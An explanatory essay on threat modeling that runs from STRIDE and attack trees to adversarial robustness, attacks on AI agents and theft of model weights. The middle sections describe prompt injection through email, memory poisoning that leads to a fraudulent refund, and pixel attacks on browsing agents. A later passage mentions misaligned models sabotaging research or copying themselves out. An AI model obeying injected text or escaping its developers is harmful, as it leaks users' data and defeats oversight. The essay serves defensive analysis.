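# Threat Modeling: From Security Engineering to Arguments About AI Risk

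## How security engineers build a threat model

Threat modeling means working out what could go wrong with a system, who might make it go wrong and what to do about it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. It comes from software security. Microsoft wrote down its first formal method in 1999, and regulators have since begun to require the practice. *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*, a 2026 retrospective by Shostack + Associates, gives the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration as examples. AI researchers have borrowed the term and parts of the method, but they often use the term to mean something narrower or entirely different.

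An asset is anything of value that needs protecting. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, lists passwords, credit card data and customer trust as examples. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), written for Microsoft's product teams, defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system's resources, so an accident can be a threat. A vulnerability is the flaw that lets the threat happen, and an attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit that flaw.

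An adversary is an agent or process that selects for outcomes the defender wants to prevent. Engineers describe one by its goals, knowledge, access and resources. Selection distinguishes an adversary from bad luck. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues for Microsoft's developer magazine, points out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random might look irrelevant, but an attacker can set up the conditions that trigger it.

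A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that the designers trust to different degrees. The system needs to check whatever crosses that boundary, such as a request from the public internet to a company's server.

Practitioners use these words more loosely than the definitions suggest. Shostack noted in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that colleagues used "threat" for both the person attacking a system and the thing that might go wrong.

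### Four questions

When Adam Shostack joined Microsoft in 2006, he was first told that threat modeling wasn't working and that he should fix it. The process then had about 17 steps, beginning with "list all your assumptions", which Shostack considers impossible. It worked well with an expert in the room but was unreliable without one. Over the next eight years he reduced it to four questions, which *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains almost word by word.

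To answer "What are we working on?", the team needs a shared picture of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" pulls in everything the team has already finished, which is hard to change. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain, so that executives and engineers can both answer it without first settling what counts as a threat. In response to "What are we going to do about it?", the team can reduce a risk, remove the feature that creates it, pass the risk to someone else or accept it.

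The last question is "Did we do a good job?" At first it meant a fairly mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed them. Shostack later widened it to include whether the work was effective and efficient, and whether the people who did it would do it again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, uses the wording "Did we do a good enough job?" That wording suits beginners, who need to judge today's work without an arbitrary standard of "good". Shostack's reservation is that it draws attention away from the long run, because "good enough" is hard to define.

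He is right to worry, because this is the question engineers are least equipped to answer. Hernan and colleagues conceded that the field had no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. A team can also answer all four questions without ever naming an adversary.

### STRIDE

The second question is too open for most engineers to answer unaided. The best-known aid is STRIDE, the checklist in Kohnfelder and Garg's memo, in which each letter stands for a kind of threat. Hernan and colleagues later paired each kind with the security property it violates.

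| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows who its users are | An eavesdropper replays a recorded bank debit to the server |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | An intruder alters a file or a message in transit |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: users can't act and then deny it | A user denies sending a message that carries no signature |
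| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | An intruder reads another user's files |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | A flood of network packets crashes a server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization: users do only what they have permission to do | An ordinary user acquires an administrator's powers |

To apply the list, Microsoft's engineers used a procedure called "STRIDE per element". They start with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (files, databases), data flows between them, and outside parties such as people or other systems. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. The team then goes through the elements one at a time, considering only the threats that tend to affect each kind. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure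 and denial of service. Outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six threats. Shostack explains that the pairings came from Microsoft's records of past vulnerabilities, and he doesn't claim that they hold everywhere.

Hernan and colleagues model a system for an invented company whose salespeople send accounting files to a server, which uses them to compute weekly reports. Their first diagram shows nobody reading the database. The customer never mentioned a reader, but someone will read the data, so the diagram has to include them. The second draft treats the salespeople's laptops as outside the system, because an attacker who controls a laptop doesn't have to run the company's software on it. They then look for threats at each part of the diagram. On the flow from sales staff to server, someone could read or change the figures in transit, or knock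 the server offline on the last day of a quarter. At the collection process, a salesperson might overwrite old figures and deny it.

The flow from the analysis process to its database lies wholly inside a trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues would still examine it, because the boundary may be in the wrong place, but they would examine the exposed flow more closely. They sympathize both with the strict theorist, who would skip the inner flow because the designers trust everything inside the boundary, and with the practitioner, who would answer that anything can fail.

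Even after this walk, they had not asked whether the flow had any defense against replayed messages, a question on a ready-made list of known attacks. Hernan and colleagues leave the answer open, but without such a defense, a salesperson competing for a holiday could submit the same sales twice.

STRIDE has gaps even when engineers apply it carefully. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a university course chapter co-written by the person who assembled the acronym, gives the example of a misconfigured medical device that injures a patient, a physical harm that none of the six categories covers. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a new method for cloud-based and decentralized organizations, adds in its review of older methods that the categories don't identify the actor and that the number of threats becomes very large on any sizable diagram. Kohnfelder and Garg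 themselves put the rogue administrator, who has "godlike powers", outside the six categories and admitted that software could do very little about the problem.

A deeper problem with analyzing a system part by part is that it can miss threats created by combining the parts. Hernan and colleagues could not show that components which each resist spoofing still resist it when combined. They thought threats often appear only at that point, because the larger system breaks an assumption that one of the components relied on.

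### How much the method finds

For years nobody had measured how well threat modeling works. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system over three successive years of a course. In the first two years, ten teams of about four students worked on a version without security controls, spending an average of 25 hours per team. On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 wrong ones and missed 39. Teams averaged 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including the time spent writing them up.

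On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were real, but the team found only 36% of the threats present. In the third year, four teams analyzed a version with login and permission controls and did slightly worse, with figures of 76% and 31%, at a rate of 0.5 threats per hour. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, but also reported 15 false ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or normal in difficulty, so most had little idea how much they were missing.

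The participants were novices, and experienced engineers might miss fewer threats. But the participants had attended three lectures, which is more training than the two hours at most that Shostack estimated was typical at Microsoft. The researchers counted missed threats using only the entries in a published catalog that they had decided were applicable. They didn't count real threats absent from the catalog, so the true share of missed threats may well be higher than 64%.

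Later experiments have mostly compared variants. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference in precision or productivity between analyzing a system element by element and interaction by interaction. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared assessing risk at the start with assessing it at the end. Participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, though not at a faster rate. The others finished early and found more minor threats. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that there is little research on what companies actually do. Regulators now require threat modeling, but the evidence on it is thin.

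### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, whereas STRIDE starts from the parts of a system. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on branches, each of which can branch again. The attacker needs to achieve only one child of an OR node, but every child of an AND node.

Schneier's example is a safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination, or having installed it badly in the first place. Learning the combination means finding it written down or getting it from the owner, and the owner might give it up to a bribe, a threat or an eavesdropper. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers. Once each end point has a price, the rest is arithmetic. If the children of a node cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the node itself costs:

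min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) at an OR node

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ at an AND node

An attacker chooses the cheapest route and must pay for every step it requires. Suppose the attacker has no special equipment and so can't cut the safe open. In Schneier's illustrative figures, the cheapest remaining route is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the defender raises that person's salary and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten the owner for that amount. Raising the bribe further, even to $1 million, would not make the attack more expensive.

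Schneier draws the same lesson from PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users argued about how long its keys should be, though an attacker could record their keystrokes or watch their screens much more easily than break a key. He compares relying on a longer key to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

An attack-defense tree adds the defender's moves to a plain tree, which contains only the attacker's. Each countermeasure goes under the attack it hinders, and the attacker's way around it can go under the countermeasure. Engineers can then compare the whole tree with and without a given defense. *Attack Trees* (Gadyatskaya, 2018), a set of university slides, gives an example that uses probabilities instead of costs. A thief gets at some data remotely with probability 0.094 or physically with probability 0.135, so the chance that at least one route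 works is 1 − (1 − 0.094)(1 − 0.135), or about 22%. The best set of countermeasures reduces this to about 1.3%.

Figures like these are less certain than they look. The formula treats the two routes as independent, and Gadyatskaya warns that data for such low-level actions do not exist. The tree may also lack a branch, and nothing in the finished tree would reveal the gap. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, imagines a safe whose designers never thought of someone pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer.

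The idea is older than Schneier's 1999 article, which Gadyatskaya credits for it. Schneier's patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, dates from December 1998, and Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* credits earlier trees to Ed Amoroso's 1994 textbook on computer security.

### Other frameworks

Other common threat modeling tools serve different purposes. Analysts use LINDDUN to identify threats to people's privacy, with seven categories that mirror STRIDE's six. They use PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, to find the realistic attacks that would hurt the business most. OCTAVE, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps them identify the assets an organization depends on and the risks to those assets. The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of what real intruders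 have done.

LINDDUN was created because a list made for security missed many privacy threats. *TRACE* draws the general lesson that a threat model is strongest when its categories match the kind of risk being modeled.

Language models now do some of this work. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that generated 8,100 STRIDE threats and matched them to ATT&CK entries in minutes, while manual work can take hours or days. The model made up the ATT&CK identifier in 93 cases, just over 1%. Even when the identifier is real, the threat may not make sense for the system being modeled.

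### Every attacker, or the likely ones

The defender must also decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Cryptographers have the most demanding answer. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if it fell into enemy hands, as long as the key did not. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that designs leak, and a defender can replace a stolen key far more easily than a stolen design. Hernan and colleagues give software engineers the same rule under the name "open design": "Assume the attackers have the sources and the specs."

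Modern cryptographers go further and write the attacker down as a mathematical object. They fix what the attacker knows, what it can do and how much computation it can afford, and they define what would count as a win. For encryption, a standard version is a game. The attacker knows the algorithm and can obtain the encryption of any message it likes. It then submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one, chosen by a coin flip, and guesses which. The scheme is secure if

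Pr[the attacker guesses right] ≤ 1/2 + ε

for every attacker within the limits, where ε is negligibly small. The word "every" does the work. Nobody has to imagine the attacker's strategy or estimate how likely it is, because the claim covers strategies that no one has thought of yet. The price is that the claim stops dead at the limits, and usually rests on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Schneier's keystroke recorder wins against PGP without playing the game at all.

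Most organizations can't specify their systems that tightly, so they rank attackers instead. They ask who would plausibly attack, with what skill and money, and spend where probability times damage is highest. Schneier recommends matching the attack tree to the attacker. A defender worried about organized crime must consider expensive attacks by people willing to risk jail, while one worried about bored graduate students can usually leave out bribery and blackmail. This limits the work but makes the result depend on guesses about people. Shostack found such guesses especially hard for software that ships everywhere, since different customers have different enemies. The probabilities also change because an attacker who meets a defense goes elsewhere, as the thugs did once the bribe became too expensive.

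Security engineers disagree about how much to try to think like an attacker. Microsoft's current guidance calls this the most important and difficult part of the job, and warns that STRIDE is no substitute for it. Schneier describes something close to this as the security mindset, the habit of asking how one could make a system fail. In Shostack's experience, the advice to think like an attacker meant nothing to many engineers, who were embarrassed to admit it. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see how such advice feels. The Manifesto also cautions against exaggerated attention to adversaries. The two sides may have different people in mind, since a checklist is most useful to novices, who would otherwise miss whole categories of threats.

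Arguments about AI draw on both traditions, sometimes in the same paper. The demand that a safeguard hold against any attacker, or any model, within stated limits comes from cryptography. Estimates of which misuse is likely enough to justify spending money to prevent it come from the tradition of ranking attackers. Evidence that refutes one kind of claim may not refute the other.

The phrase "threat model" has changed meaning as it spread from security to AI. In security, it means an account of a system, what can go wrong with it and who could cause that. In machine learning papers, it generally means only the assumptions about the attacker, such as what it knows and what it may change, the part cryptographers write down first. In papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, it means a causal story of how AI leads to catastrophe, which may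 not involve an attacker.

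## Attacks on AI models and agents

Machine learning researchers concentrate on the attacker because a model can fail even when the software around it has no bugs. The model's behavior comes from data, and an attacker can corrupt that data, alter an input or study the outputs.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An agent here is a language model with memory and tools, such as a browser or an email account, that carries out tasks over several steps. The attacker may be outside the system, inside it as an ordinary user, or upstream as a supplier of models or tools. A black-box attacker knows only the inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker knows the design but not the weights, and a white-box attacker knows everything. The goal is to breach confidentiality, integrity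 or availability, and persistence distinguishes a single interaction from a long campaign.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or looks up. In model extraction, the attacker builds a working copy of a model from its answers to many queries, rather than stealing the file of weights.

| Attack | Position | Knowledge | Goal | Persistence |
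|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering pixels on a web page that an agent views | Outsider | White box, or black box using an attack built on another model | Integrity | One interaction |
| Poisoning documents that an agent looks up | Outsider who can add documents | Black box | Integrity | Lasting |
| Poisoning a model in training so that a hidden trigger changes its behavior | Supplier | White box during training | Integrity | Lasting |
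| Model extraction | Outsider who can send queries | Black box | Confidentiality | Lasting |

The attacker's position matters most when designers misjudge it. Chu describes an experiment in which researchers added five documents to a collection of more than 10,000 and corrupted over 90% of the answers they targeted. The designers of such systems had expected hostile questions from users, but this attack came through the documents.

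*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, also classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, such as training data, labels, source code or the model's parameters. A backdoor attack usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to plant a pattern in the data and then present it to the model. According to the taxonomy, researchers study white-box attackers, who are rarer in practice, because defenders want to know how a system holds up in the worst case.

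None of these axes limits how far the attacker may change an input. Researchers on evasion have argued about that limit for years.

### The small-change attacker

In the early experiments that started this research, a change to an image too small for a person to notice was enough to make a classifier give it a different label. The usual threat model turns "small" into a number. Write the image as a list of pixel values x, and the attacker's change as a list d of the same length. The Lp norm measures the size of the change:

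‖d‖ₚ = (|d₁|ᵖ + |d₂|ᵖ + … + |dₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary distance. As p grows without limit it becomes the L∞ norm, which is simply the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker may add any d whose norm is at most ε. The defender chooses the model's weights θ to make the worst result as mild as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε of Loss(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model, y is the correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The average runs over the training images. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the defender solves the outer one.

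A toy classifier takes the brightness of four pixels on a scale from 0 to 100, adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. An image with values 65, 50, 65 and 50 gives a total of 30, so it is labeled "cat". An L∞ limit of 10 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 10. The most damaging change lowers the first and third values by 10 and raises the second and fourth by 10, which gives 55, 60, 55 and 60. The total falls to −10 and the label changes. Real photographs have far more pixels, so even much smaller changes to each one can add up in the same way.

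The attack fails under an L2 limit of 10 because that d has an L2 norm of 20, and the best change within the limit lowers the total only to 10. In the terms of *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), the classifier is "locally robust" at this image for the L2 norm but not for L∞. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives researchers a related rule: if a defense is claimed to be robust only within an L2 limit, an attack using L∞ changes may be worth publishing, but it does not disprove the claim unless it also stays within that limit.

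The promise has the same form as the cryptographer's game, and the same weakness: it says nothing about an attacker who ignores the limit.

### Would a real attacker accept the limit?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues called most published defenses answers to "abstract, toy games" and asked researchers to name at least one real situation in which the rules of those games would apply.

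Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The streamer has to keep the fight watchable but doesn't need to hide the changes, since the viewers are on the streamer's side. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes nearly every pixel by a large amount. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attackers can only make changes that no person could detect. The next group can make noticeable changes as long as the content survives. Two other groups can choose their own starting image, but one must produce something that looks unsuspicious and the other something that carries required content. The last group can submit anything. The norm roughly describes the most restricted group, for which real examples are hardest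 to find.

Attackers also don't have to limit themselves to small changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that they have fooled image classifiers by rotating or shifting a picture, or just by trying likely inputs until one worked.

The norm's defenders mostly accept that it leaves things out. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses, describes robustness to small changes as "necessary but not sufficient". A classifier is faulty if its answer changes when nothing visible has changed, regardless of who finds the fault. The norm also sets an exact limit, so two laboratories can test the same claim, which they can't easily do with "unsuspicious to a person". *RobustBench* adds that models trained to resist small changes have proved useful for other purposes, such as transferring what they have learned to a new task and making models easier to interpret.

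Gilmer and colleagues agreed that such errors are worth removing, but wanted researchers to present the work as a contribution to machine learning in general rather than as security. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce the norm as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

A model that withstands everything an attacker can do will also withstand small changes, so passing the test is necessary for full robustness. But passing it protects the copyright detector only if robustness to small changes also brings robustness to cropping. *RobustBench* cites work that found some benefit against kinds of change not used in training. That makes the norm a reasonable research tool, but it doesn't answer the complaint about security, which I think Gilmer and colleagues state in full.

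Researchers have largely stopped using the norm for language models, because text has no good equivalent of a small change. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. Chu reports that training methods with formal guarantees work only on restricted kinds of input, and that extending them to free text is still an open problem. Vassilev and colleagues still define evasion partly by distance from the original input, but they classify attacks on generative models by who supplies the text and what it achieves.

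Research on agents that look at screens has revived the threat model in which an attacker can make only small changes to an input. In one experiment that Chu describes, researchers imperceptibly altered fewer than 5% of a web page's pixels and succeeded in 67% of their attacks on browsing agents. Letting the agent reflect or search through more options sometimes made the attacks more successful. Limiting the attacker to small changes is easier to justify here than it was for the boxing match, because a page that people also visit has to look normal to them.

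### Attacks designed for the defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. It is the natural test for anyone who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle, and many published defenses have failed it. Gilmer and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner broke many existing methods for detecting manipulated inputs.

They attribute the failures to who moves first. When the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can train a detector on the recognizable pattern in the inputs it produces. But an attacker who can see the detector can design around it, so the defender has no fixed pattern to learn. A detector that catches every published attack may therefore miss every attack developed later.

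An average score over several attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose a defense always stops nine known attacks but never stops a tenth. Its average score is 90%, but an attacker who knows the defense will use the tenth attack every time. *RobustBench* repeats this criticism of an earlier benchmark that reported average performance over several attacks instead of the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks can't do.

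Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography. Developers adopt most defenses because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them. The same applies to language models. For example, Chu notes that filters that look for strange text miss attacks written in fluent prose. A defense's published success rate reflects only the attacks it was tested against, and the rate against a determined attacker is probably lower.

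### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. It reads the user's mailbox, remembers facts between sessions and sends email in the user's name. A first diagram might look like this, with each vertical bar marking a trust boundary:

outside sender → | mailbox → model → sending tool | → recipient

The company's mail server checks messages as they arrive, and everything between the bars belongs to the company. But the mailbox is full of text written by strangers, and a message that passes the spam filter is still a stranger's message. The diagram needs another boundary between the mailbox and the model. It needs one between the model and the sending tool as well, because the model's requests may now reflect what a stranger wants:

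outside sender → | mailbox → | model → | sending tool | → recipient

The user's own requests reach the model by a separate route. The strict theorist from the accounting example, who skips flows inside a trust boundary, would have skipped the most important one here.

STRIDE then gives the team six things to look for.

| Threat | What could go wrong with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Text in an email passes for a request from the user |
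| Tampering | An outsider gets a false fact into the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | The log shows that the assistant sent a message, but not whose words prompted it |
| Information disclosure | The assistant forwards a private thread to an outsider |
| Denial of service | A flood of long messages uses up the assistant's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger who could only deliver mail gains the use of the user's right to send it |

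Prompt injection, in which the model follows an outsider's text as if it were the user's instruction, fits several rows at once. In Chu's example, a user asks an agent to summarize an email thread, and a line in one of the emails causes the agent to forward the thread to all the user's contacts. The agent treats the line as the user's request, acts on it with the user's permissions, and leaks the user's mail.

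Conventional mail software displays the body of a message but never treats it as instructions. A language model that handles email receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's message in one stream of text. Developers can label each part, but the labels are text in the same stream. A model trained to respect the labels tends to do so, but training doesn't enforce the separation as ordinary software would.

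Chu describes the intended order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator (the business deploying the agent), user and environment, which includes web pages and incoming mail. Agents often treat text from the environment as authoritative anyway, and Chu attributes every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to this one failure. The explanation is persuasive for email. However, Chu was the only person who classified the papers, and a cause this general would fit almost any attack that arrives through a tool.

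In response, *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and the corruption of an agent's memory or reasoning. The email example suggests that the old categories already catch most of the consequences of these attacks. The new category reminds engineers to look for the cause, which is useful to those who would not otherwise think of an email as a source of commands.

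They also automate the analysis. Three image-reading models each examine a system diagram and list threats, and a fourth model combines the lists. The developers trained the first three on about 1,200 records that software had generated and annotated. Their evaluation begins with training and validation loss, which measures how closely a model reproduces such annotations. Loss doesn't measure what share of the threats in a real system the tool would find, and the students using STRIDE by hand found only a small share.

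### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

If no filter reliably stops prompt injection, designers can assume that some attacks will get through. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends this approach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP advises developers to limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go.

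The limits on the email assistant could depend on what it has read. Until it opens outside mail, it can send whatever the user asks. Once a stranger's text enters the session, the program around the model blocks sending, allows it only to addresses the user had already given, or shows the user each draft and waits for approval. The program has to enforce these limits because a fooled model can't be relied on to follow them.

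An assistant under this rule can't answer routine mail unattended, and users who approve fifty drafts a day may stop reading them. The rule also doesn't prevent the injection itself, so the assistant could still give its user a false summary.

Memory makes the limit harder to enforce. Chu imagines a customer support agent that reads a document attached to a ticket and stores an instruction from it as a fact. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent retrieves the stored instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session looks routine in the logs. A restriction that ends with the session would not prevent this, so the "untrusted" label has to stay with the text for as long as the agent keeps it.

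Security specialists consider this work urgent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed industry leaders, officials and researchers, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the areas they considered. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

### Three catalogs of attacks

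A team that has drawn its diagram can check it against public catalogs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, follows an attacker's progress through a system. OWASP (2026) ranks ten risks for applications built on language models, and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines and classifies types of attack.

| | ATLAS | OWASP list | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Release 2026.07 | August 2026 | March 2025 |
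| What it catalogs | Attackers' techniques, under 16 tactics from reconnaissance to impact | Ten risks, in order of priority | Attacks, by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge |
| Main basis | Research and incidents, with a maturity label on each technique | Expert rankings compared with thousands of incidents | Research literature |
| Failures without an attacker | Outside its scope | Included | Outside its scope |

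The three sources would describe the hijacked email assistant differently. ATLAS would present the attack as a sequence of steps, from gaining access to taking data out. In the OWASP list, the attack would combine prompt injection, ranked first, with excessive agency, ranked third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The NIST taxonomy would classify the attack as indirect prompt injection, which it lists under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use the method against all three.

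OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk is open to question, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the same could be said of any risk with few recorded incidents. The case for excessive agency is stronger. OWASP quotes security company founder Michael Bargury, who singles it out as the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly.

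The OWASP list also includes misinformation, which a model can produce even when nobody is attacking it. This use of "threat" is closer to the broad meaning in Microsoft's 1999 memo than to the meaning in most machine learning papers.

All three catalogs have gaps, and these change over time. In December 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) judged that ATLAS did not cover tools or multi-agent systems. The report gave Cisco's own framework full marks on every dimension. By May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) had reported more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques, wider coverage of agents and a move to monthly releases.

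Chu points out that attacks with the same OWASP label can need entirely different defenses. A poisoned document calls for controls on what enters the library, while a hostile prompt from a user has to be handled at the model. Adding more entries won't solve this problem, because a label doesn't tell a team where to put the defense. To work that out, the team has to check its own diagram for the boundary that the attack crosses.

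## Theft and misuse of AI models

The attacker who hijacks an email assistant wants the user's mail. Other people try to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, or open an account and use the model to do harm. Threat modeling from security engineering suits theft much better than misuse.

### Stealing the weights

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Someone who steals a model pays only to run it, and also escapes the developer's safeguards and monitoring. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 experts, searched for real cases and listed 38 attack vectors for such a theft, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in.

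The list resembles an attack tree made mostly of OR branches, because an attacker usually needs only one undefended vector. But Schneier's method of pricing each branch works poorly when the attacker is a state, because a state that has already paid to develop a way to break into a popular browser can reuse it for very little. Nevo and colleagues therefore rank attackers by five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and estimate how likely each level is to succeed with each vector. The last column below gives their estimates for bribery.

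| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Chance that bribery works |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | 20% or less |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 20% or less |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | 60–80% |
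| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | 60–80% |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion | Over 80% |

RAND (2024) matches each type of attacker to a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system should probably stop it. RAND introduces a defense against a method of attack at the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20% chance of succeeding with that method. For bribery that is SL3, where RAND recommends running a program to detect insider threats, giving fewer people access to the weights, and requiring those people to use software that hinders copying. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for employees and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 everyone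 who enters is supervised, and the weights stay on an isolated network except when customers are using the model.

Limits on the rate of outgoing data protect against theft by a bribed employee because the model weights are so large. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes per second, one terabyte would take almost four months to transfer. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

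The percentages are less precise than they look in the table. They are a rough center of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the theft then fails. Each estimate also covers only one operation. If an attack has a 20% chance of working and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. RAND describes the lowest score as "likely infeasible", but the chance that some attack succeeds is higher for a company with several attackers.

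The experts agreed most about weak attackers and least about states. Some believed SL3 would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously slow an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The scale is therefore least certain for the attacks with the highest stakes, but it still gives companies and governments a common way to specify which attacker they mean.

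### Secrets in people's heads, and an insider that is a model

A rival may not need the weights if it learns how to train an equally good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to such know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five security levels of its own. An insight can fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it. The main defense is compartmentalization, which means that few people know the whole of anything. At the top two levels, this could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so compartmentalization hinders their work more than guarding a server room does.

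Engineers have begun to turn SL5 into requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special chips. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The design puts the model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and requires two people to authorize critical operations.

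The draft also counts misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as "a distinct form of insider threat". Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. The draft has no measures specific to this threat, on the grounds that defenses against states largely cover it. That is reasonable for the limit on outgoing data, which works no matter who sends it, but less so for background checks and interviews with references, which have no obvious equivalent for a model.

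### When the harm falls on someone else

A person who wants a model's help with fraud may not have to break into anything. They can open an account, make a request and receive an answer without exposing the developer's confidential data, disrupting its servers or gaining unauthorized permissions. A STRIDE analysis of the developer's system could therefore find no threats, even if victims lose their savings to the fraud.

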